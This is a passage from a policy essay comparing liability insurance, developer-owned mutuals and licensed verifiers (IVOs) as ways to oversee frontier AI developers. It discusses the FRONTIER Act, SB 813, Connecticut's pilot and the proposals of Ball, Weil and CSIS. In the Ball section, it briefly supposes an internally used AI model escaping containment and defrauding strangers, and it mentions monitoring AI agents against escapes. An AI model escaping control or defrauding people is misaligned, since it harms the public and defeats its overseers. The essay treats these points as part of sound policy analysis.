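Anthropic's view matters because it is one of the few companies a mandate would cover. In a 2024 letter on a California AI bill, it asked the state to hold developers responsible for catastrophes they caused instead of enforcing safety rules beforehand, and to treat the quality of a developer's safety plan as evidence of whether the developer had taken reasonable care. By November 2026 it had delayed training its next model and was asking for mandatory checks on AI. Sellers (2026) suggests in *Anthropic slams the brakes on AI development (again). Should we be worried?* that the company's position on liability may matter most to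 insurers.

The choice between reasonable care and strict liability matters especially for a mutual, which the institute's bill would suit better than the Senate's duty of care. Under a duty of care, developers must do what a reasonable developer would do, and courts would probably judge that by what other developers do. If those developers also owned the insurer, they would all save money by keeping the usual standard low and their written records thin. A mutual under the Senate's duty of care could therefore make developers less honest than they would be without one, unless the commerce secretary demanded thorough enough proof to make up for it.

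### Cost, competition and regulation

A premium that Anthropic could earn in a day might ruin a smaller company. The $2 billion policy would cost a developer with $400 million in yearly revenue 30–50% of that revenue. Trout suggests scaling the required cover to a developer's level of activity. That makes the mandate affordable, but a small developer's model could help a terrorist as much as a large one's. Scaling also works badly for a developer that releases its model weights publicly, because nobody can measure how much people use them.

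If no insurer will sell the cover and the developers fail to form a mutual, a mandate to insure becomes a ban. Trout calls stopping AI development for lack of insurance a "pyrrhic victory", which is why he wants a forced pool as a fallback. People who think frontier AI is too dangerous to build might be content with the ban. In Shavell's model, a premium works as intended when it drives out an activity that does society more harm than good. But insurers may refuse to cover a risk because they don't understand it, even if it is low, so their refusal is poor evidence that the activity should stop.

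Some supporters, including CSIS, want insurance to speed up the adoption of AI. Trout and colleagues describe how it has enabled new technologies from shipping to nuclear power, but Trout has also argued that premiums could slow the race between developers. Both effects are possible, since a catastrophe premium makes frontier models more expensive to develop, while cover for ordinary failures makes customers more willing to use them. If the boost to adoption is stronger, insurance could make each use of AI safer and still increase the total risk.

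The effect on competition depends on which kinds of insurer the law accepts. If it accepted captives, the richest companies could insure themselves and their smaller rivals would face very high prices, so barring captives helps the smaller firms. Under a mutual, a new developer would have to apply to its competitors for permission to operate, and show them its models. American insurers are exempt from much of federal antitrust law, but not when they organise a boycott, so Trout concludes that the mutual could not shut companies out arbitrarily. It could still adopt a standard that its members already met, so a regulator would have to be able to tell a safety requirement from a barrier to entry.

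Trout takes seriously the worry that private oversight would discourage governments from building their own expertise. He answers that private and government oversight often support each other. Insurers helped develop the case for airbags and then lobbied for a law requiring them, and the threat of government action can keep private overseers strict. Both depend on a government that is able to act. If officials left the subject to insurers for ten years, the threat would be much weaker.

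Insurers might also use their influence to make it harder for victims to sue. Trout replies that lawyers for injured people lobby too, that courts tend to award more against insured defendants, and that a study of American liability reforms in the 1970s and 1980s found surprisingly little sign of insurers' influence. The study looked at ordinary insurers, which can charge higher premiums when liability expands, but the companies that own an AI mutual would also pay its premiums and face the lawsuits, and some of them are among the richest in the world.

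## Insurers or licensed verifiers: who should check developers for the government

A government that lacks the staff to inspect AI developers can leave the work to insurers. A bill before the US House of Representatives would instead leave it to independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies licensed by the government to assess developers against safety goals. The developer usually chooses and pays the IVO, which rarely owes anything if the developer's model later causes harm.

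### How licensed verification would work

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called this idea "regulatory markets" in 2023. In their version, the government licenses several private regulators for the same field, and each company must pick one but can switch. The regulators compete on cost and efficiency. Hadfield and Clark expect them to invent new ways of checking companies, including some that use AI.

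In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes a voluntary scheme that rewards developers for joining. If a developer passed a private body's yearly audits, victims could not sue it for harm that its customers did with its models. Ball compares AI to the telephone network, whose owners do not pay when a caller defrauds someone. The protection would not apply if the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or if the harm came from its own use of a model, for example if a model it was using internally escaped and defrauded strangers.

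Ball foresees that developers might choose the most lenient body, so under his proposal, if the government revoked a body's licence for negligence, every developer it had certified would immediately lose its protection from lawsuits. Careful developers would then have a reason to avoid a lax body, because they could lose their protection after another client's accident. Ball admits that this penalty is crude. If four of the five largest developers used the same lax body, revoking its licence would expose most of the industry to lawsuits, and officials might well hesitate.

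### Where the idea stands in law

California's SB 813, which failed in 2026, followed Ball's approach. According to Weil, it would have shielded developers from liability if they met the standards of a private organisation accredited by the state's attorney general. Fathom, a non-profit where Ball was a fellow when he wrote his paper, backed the bill.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) contains no such shield and would make verification compulsory for developers that, over the previous three years, have taken in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. (Anthropic took in more than three times the revenue threshold in a single quarter of 2026.) Each would have to hire an IVO licensed by the Commerce Department to judge how well the developer controls catastrophic risks. The bill defines these as risks of killing or seriously injuring more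 than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion of property damage, in one incident.

The test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An insurer would not apply this test, because it pays for the harm and gets none of the benefit.

A developer would have to show the IVO its unredacted records and give it access to staff and systems. Refusing could cost the developer up to $1 million a day, or $365 million over a year, which is about two days of Anthropic's revenue. A court could also order the developer to comply. The IVO would have to describe any important limit on its access in its report, so the government would at least know that the developer had held something back.

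The Commerce Department would have to revoke an IVO's licence if a model the IVO had verified turned out to be inadequately controlled. The IVO could keep its licence by showing that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. This gives an IVO a good reason to report its doubts rather than be lenient, though it might report so many that officials miss the serious ones.

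Other parts of the bill make it easier for IVOs to be lenient. Large developers would also need a yearly audit of whether they follow their own safety plans, and the bill forbids them to tie that auditor's pay to the results. It doesn't ban this for IVOs, whose conflicts of interest it leaves to later regulations. It protects IVOs from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes. People who were seriously injured, and the families of those who died, would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, while people who lost only property could not sue the IVO at all.

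DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes an earlier draft that would have made all large frontier developers hire IVOs, not only the very largest. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported some industry pushback against the audits, though that may not be why the sponsors narrowed the requirement. They introduced the bill on 23 July 2026, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still listed it as pending in committee in early September. If it does not pass before this Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

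Connecticut has gone furthest. In May 2026 it enacted a broad AI law, summarised in Hunton's *Connecticut Signs Comprehensive AI Bill into Law*, that includes a pilot programme for up to five IVOs. In the version of the bill that the staff of the Connecticut General Assembly (2026) analysed in April, the pilot runs from July 2027 to June 2030, and a developer can use its verification as evidence when someone sues it over an injury or damaged property. It cannot do so if it materially misled the IVO, acted recklessly or failed to make a correction that the IVO required.

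The rule about misleading the IVO works much like rescission, because a developer that lied loses the benefit just when it needs it. But the rule deters lying only if the developer expects someone to sue. Connecticut also requires each IVO to share data with the attorney general and report every year, so the state should learn something about developers even without a lawsuit.

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new verification duties on developers. Connecticut's pilot might survive because joining it is voluntary. A state law that only required insurance might survive too, but one that made developers give an insurer access to their test results probably would not.

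### Weil's case for insurers

Weil thinks that IVOs would repeat the failure of the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Companies that issued securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them, so a strict agency could lose business to a more lenient one. An IVO that hopes a developer will hire it again has the same reason to be lenient. Supporters reply that the government can revoke a lax IVO's licence. But officials would need to understand the technology well to spot lax assessments reliably, and Weil points out that the usual argument for private verification is that governments lack people who do.

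He thinks a liability shield would make matters worse. A developer that must pay for harm has a reason to look for any precaution worth its cost, whereas one with a shield needs to do only what earns the shield.

He would put insurers in the IVOs' place, in roughly these steps:

1. The law sets the minimum cover that a developer must hold, and the state checks that insurers are solvent.
2. The insurer assesses the developer, either with its own specialists or through an outside firm that answers to the insurer.
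3. The insurer keeps watching during the policy and can make cover depend on fixing a problem.
4. A major change, such as a new frontier training run, leads to a new assessment.
5. A developer that is hard to assess pays more, a surcharge that Weil likens to a tax on opacity.
6. The insurer must disclose its risk assessments and is liable for false ones.

Weil borrows a practice from workers' compensation to handle a fast-changing business. An employer estimates its payroll at the start of the year, and the insurer adjusts the premium at the end, when the true figure is known. An AI developer could estimate its computing power in the same way. It would gain little by underestimating, as long as the insurer could check the final figure.

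The difference in incentives can be large. Suppose a developer has a 2% yearly chance of an accident that would use up a $1 billion policy, and wants its assessor to believe the chance is 0.5%. An insurer that accepts the lower figure prices the policy for an expected payout of $5 million a year instead of the true $20 million, so its leniency costs it $15 million a year on average. An IVO that accepts the same figure keeps a client and loses nothing unless the government notices.

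### Two safety bodies that insurers built

Supporters of IVOs often cite Underwriters Laboratories (UL), a private body that tests products and lets safe ones carry its mark. People trust UL even though manufacturers pay it. Weil replies that UL began in 1894 as the Underwriters' Electrical Bureau, backed by fire insurers who needed to know which electrical equipment might cause fires in the buildings they covered, and that it earned its reputation while it answered to those insurers. He thinks UL can rely on manufacturers' money today because buyers are usually the people a product could hurt, so they prefer products with a trustworthy mark. Frontier models, by contrast, could hurt many people who never bought them.

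Weil's second example is the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which crash-tests cars and publishes ratings. American car insurers have funded it since 1959, according to CSIS. The institute also rates how well cars avoid hitting pedestrians, who did not choose the car. This helps Weil's argument because liability insurers pay when their customers run someone over, so they have a reason to fund such tests even though car buyers alone might not care enough about pedestrians to do so.

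Both histories show that insurers will pay for honest tests when accidents cost them money. But many insurers shared the cost of each body, so none had to fear that rivals would copy research it had paid for alone. Under Weil's plan, by contrast, competing insurers would each assess a developer, which gives them less reason to fund expensive research.

The highway institute also rates carmakers, while the insurers that fund it sell cover to drivers. A carmaker that gets a bad rating can't punish those insurers by taking its business elsewhere, but an AI developer that gets a bad assessment from its insurer may switch to another. A laboratory funded by the insurers of businesses that use AI would resemble the institute more closely. It could publish ratings of any model on sale without depending on the developers, much as a crash-tester can buy a car from a dealer. But it could not test models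 that developers keep to themselves, and insurers that exclude AI losses from their policies would have little reason to fund it.

Fire insurers paid when a building burned, whether or not anyone could prove fault, so they gained only from fewer or smaller fires. Liability insurers can also gain from hiding the cause of a loss, as cyber insurance shows.

### Would insurers be stricter?

Developers would choose and pay their insurers. Weil argues that competition should still lead to accurate prices, because an insurer that charges too little loses money on claims and one that charges too much loses the customer.

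Competition can also favour the insurer that most underestimates the risk. Suppose five insurers study a developer whose true yearly chance of using up a $1 billion policy is 1%. Their estimates are 0.4%, 0.7%, 1%, 1.3% and 1.6%, which are right on average. If each charges its expected payout, the developer will buy from the most optimistic one and pay $4 million a year instead of $10 million. Experienced insurers know about this problem and add a margin, and Weil expects them to price conservatively where the evidence is thin. But an insurer that prices too low may not find out for a long time, because a developer with a 1% yearly chance of a claim has an 82% chance of going 20 years without one. Car insurers can correct such mistakes quickly because they get thousands of claims a year.

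Insurers may also be too cautious. Ball describes how uncertainty about liability caused a panic in the American insurance market in the 1980s, when vaccine makers, day-care centres and towns struggled to afford insurance or could not get it. If insurance were compulsory for AI developers, a similar panic could halt AI development.

An insurer has no financial reason to guard against losses beyond what it would pay. The table compares two precautions for a developer with a $2 billion policy, using invented numbers.

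| Precaution | Harm it makes less likely | Yearly chance of the harm | What it saves society each year | What it saves the insurer each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better containment of tests | A $1 billion break-in | Falls from 2% to 1% | $10 million | $10 million |
| Better safeguards against weapons misuse | A $500 billion attack | Falls from 0.1% to 0.05% | $250 million | $1 million |

If each precaution costs $5 million a year, the insurer will demand only the first, although the second does 25 times as much good. Weil concedes the main point, writing that the most extreme risks are unlikely to affect the premium, because the insurer could not pay for them and would have no more at stake than a paid auditor.

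His main reply is that the same precautions often reduce both kinds of harm. Tighter security, stronger containment and closer monitoring of AI agents would prevent ordinary claims and make a catastrophe less likely. He cites the break-in at Hugging Face, whose causes could also lead to a catastrophe. This argument is convincing for escapes and thefts, but less so for biological weapons, because there may be no small, frequent accidents for an insurer to guard against.

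He would also have courts award punitive damages for near misses. If an accident did $10 million of harm but had a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing $100 billion, the developer might owe another $100 million for the danger it had created. That would give it a much stronger reason to prevent near misses, but also to conceal them. Hiding this accident would save the developer $110 million instead of $10 million. Some states, including California and New York, do not let insurers pay punitive damages, so an insurer there would gain little by preventing them.

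Weil accepts that losses beyond private cover call for other measures, such as charges on rival developers, a federal backstop and targeted public oversight. This weakens his claim that the government could oversee insurers without any expertise in AI. Officials would need that expertise to oversee the extreme risks and to show that an insurer's risk assessment was false. They would also need some of it to check solvency, because they would have to estimate how much an insurer might pay out on its AI policies to tell whether it had enough capital.

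Having money at stake does not by itself give an insurer a good test. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that it is still notoriously difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what the assessor wants to know. An insurer would have a reason to pay for better evaluations, but until they exist it would face much the same uncertainty as a licensed verifier.

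### What would reach the regulator

Underwriting files are normally confidential, so a government that relied on insurers would learn little from them unless the law required insurers to disclose more. The table compares the information the government might receive.

| Information | What a regulator could learn | When | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filed prices and policy wording | How an insurer prices a class of customers and what it excludes | Usually before or soon after the insurer starts using them | Little about any one developer |
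| The premium | Roughly how risky the insurer thinks a developer is | Once a year | Also depends on the size of the policy and the cost of capital |
| Notice of cancelled cover | That an insurer no longer accepts the risk | Within days, if the law requires it | No warning before that point |
| The insurer's risk assessment, as Weil proposes | Why the insurer set its price and conditions | At each new assessment | The insurer may prefer mild wording that victims cannot use in court |
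| An IVO's report under the FRONTIER Act | Weaknesses, recommended fixes and limits on access | At least every six months | The IVO has little money at stake |

Weil argues that disclosure is already normal for insurers, who file their prices and policy forms with state regulators. But a filed price is usually a formula for many similar customers, and there are only a handful of frontier developers. States also generally don't require price filings from "surplus lines" insurers, which cover risks that ordinary insurers decline and would be natural sellers of catastrophe cover for AI.

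A large change in danger can have little effect on the premium, because much of the premium may pay for the insurer's capital. In the earlier illustration of 1,000 firms relying on one model, halving the risk cut the premium by only about 6%. Prices in a young market could easily move by more than that for other reasons. The premium might still be useful as a check on the insurer's written assessment. If an insurer told the government that a developer was safe but charged it far more than rival developers, the government could ask the insurer to explain the difference.

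Boiler and nuclear insurers already tell regulators when they withdraw cover because of a danger. This signal is hard to misread, but a developer that expects a cancellation could switch insurers first. The law should also require notice, with reasons, when a developer changes insurers or an insurer refuses an application.

The FRONTIER Act would give the government much more than this. An IVO would send each report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not suppress a bad one, whereas Anthropic had the right to suppress METR's October review. The IVO would have seven days to tell the government after learning that an earlier reassuring finding was no longer valid, or that the developer had misled the government about its fixes. It would have 72 hours to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model.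 The public would see a summary and a redacted report, and officials could challenge excessive redactions.

On this point the IVO design is clearly better than ordinary insurance, though a law could impose the same reporting duties on insurers.

### Would developers say less?

A developer may be less open with its insurer if the insurer must report what it learns to a regulator. Suppose disclosing a bad test result would raise the developer's premium by $20 million. If the insurer also had to tell a regulator, there might be a 10% chance that the regulator would suspend a model earning $50 million a day for 90 days, which adds an expected cost of $450 million. Telling the insurer would then cost the developer an expected $470 million, more than 20 times the premium increase alone.

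The evidence on how firms react to a duty to inform a regulator is indirect. The nuclear industry credits confidentiality for the frankness of its peer reviews, and companies that suffer a cyberattack tell their insurers very little because they fear lawsuits. Neither case isolates the effect of that duty.

Developers should have less to fear from an insurer that reports to the government if they must report the same facts themselves. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer would have to report a critical safety incident, such as the theft of a model's weights, within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had occurred. Every three months, large developers would also normally send the Commerce Department a summary of the risks from their own use of their models. An insurer that repeated these facts would tell the government nothing new. Requiring the insurer to pass on an engineer's unproven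 suspicion would do more harm, because the engineer might then keep it from the insurer too.

It would make sense to require insurers and IVOs to report test results, incidents and their own conclusions to the government, but let them keep frank interviews confidential. An assessor with a right to inspect records also depends less on what the developer chooses to tell it.

A developer's lawyers might also press the IVO for mild language, as breach lawyers do with investigators, because the report could be used in a lawsuit. The FRONTIER Act would exempt IVO reports from freedom of information requests to the government, but that would not by itself stop a victim's lawyers from demanding the developer's copy in court. The developer would have to keep that copy for at least five years.

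CSIS proposes a national database of AI incidents modelled on the Aviation Safety Reporting System, in which pilots and others report mistakes in confidence to NASA. NASA removes their names before sharing the reports with the regulator that could punish them. This would work well for the many businesses that use AI, but less well for frontier developers, because there are so few of them that readers could often guess which one had written a report.

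### Verifiers working for insurers

CSIS would combine the two designs. It wants governments to license IVOs and to speed up work on standards that IVOs can check. IVOs could then give insurers the information they lack about their customers' AI. CSIS is thinking mainly of businesses that use AI, but insurers of frontier developers could use IVOs' reports too.

This would partly answer Weil's objection to IVOs. An insurer that lost money by trusting a lenient IVO would stop accepting its reports, and if insurance were compulsory, a developer would need a report that some insurer accepted. The developer could still choose the most lenient of the accepted IVOs. If the insurer hired the IVO, as Weil's plan allows, the developer could not choose, and it would pay for the assessment through its premium, as boiler owners do. The government could also assign IVOs itself and charge developers a fixed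 fee. This would stop developers from choosing a lenient IVO without requiring insurance, but the IVO would still lose no money if its assessment was wrong.

The two designs conflict if verification protects developers from lawsuits, as it would have under SB 813 and would under Ball's plan. If victims could not sue a developer after a terrorist used its model, the developer's insurer would owe nothing and would have no financial reason to check the safeguards against terrorists.

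The FRONTIER Act has no such shield for developers, and Weil thinks an amendment could connect its IVOs to insurance. But the bill requires IVOs to be independent of the AI industry, so an insurer funded by developers' premiums, or a mutual owned by developers, might not qualify. The bill also gives IVOs immunity that, read literally, covers "all claims for loss" from a catastrophe involving a model they assessed. An insurer that was also an IVO could therefore argue that it did not have to pay the claims it had insured. Congress could avoid both problems by requiring insurers and IVOs to be separate companies.

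CSIS admits that leaving public safety to private firms that do not answer to voters is uncomfortable, but argues that the alternative is often no rule at all. Congress debated cybersecurity for decades and passed only narrow laws, while insurers' requirements shaped what companies did. The discomfort is greater with IVOs than with insurers, because the FRONTIER Act would have IVOs judge whether a model's benefits to society outweigh a risk of mass death, while an insurer has to estimate only what it might owe. Under a combined system, the IVO could report how dangerous a model is and how well the developer controls it, the insurer could set a price, and an elected government could decide whether the benefits justify the remaining risk.
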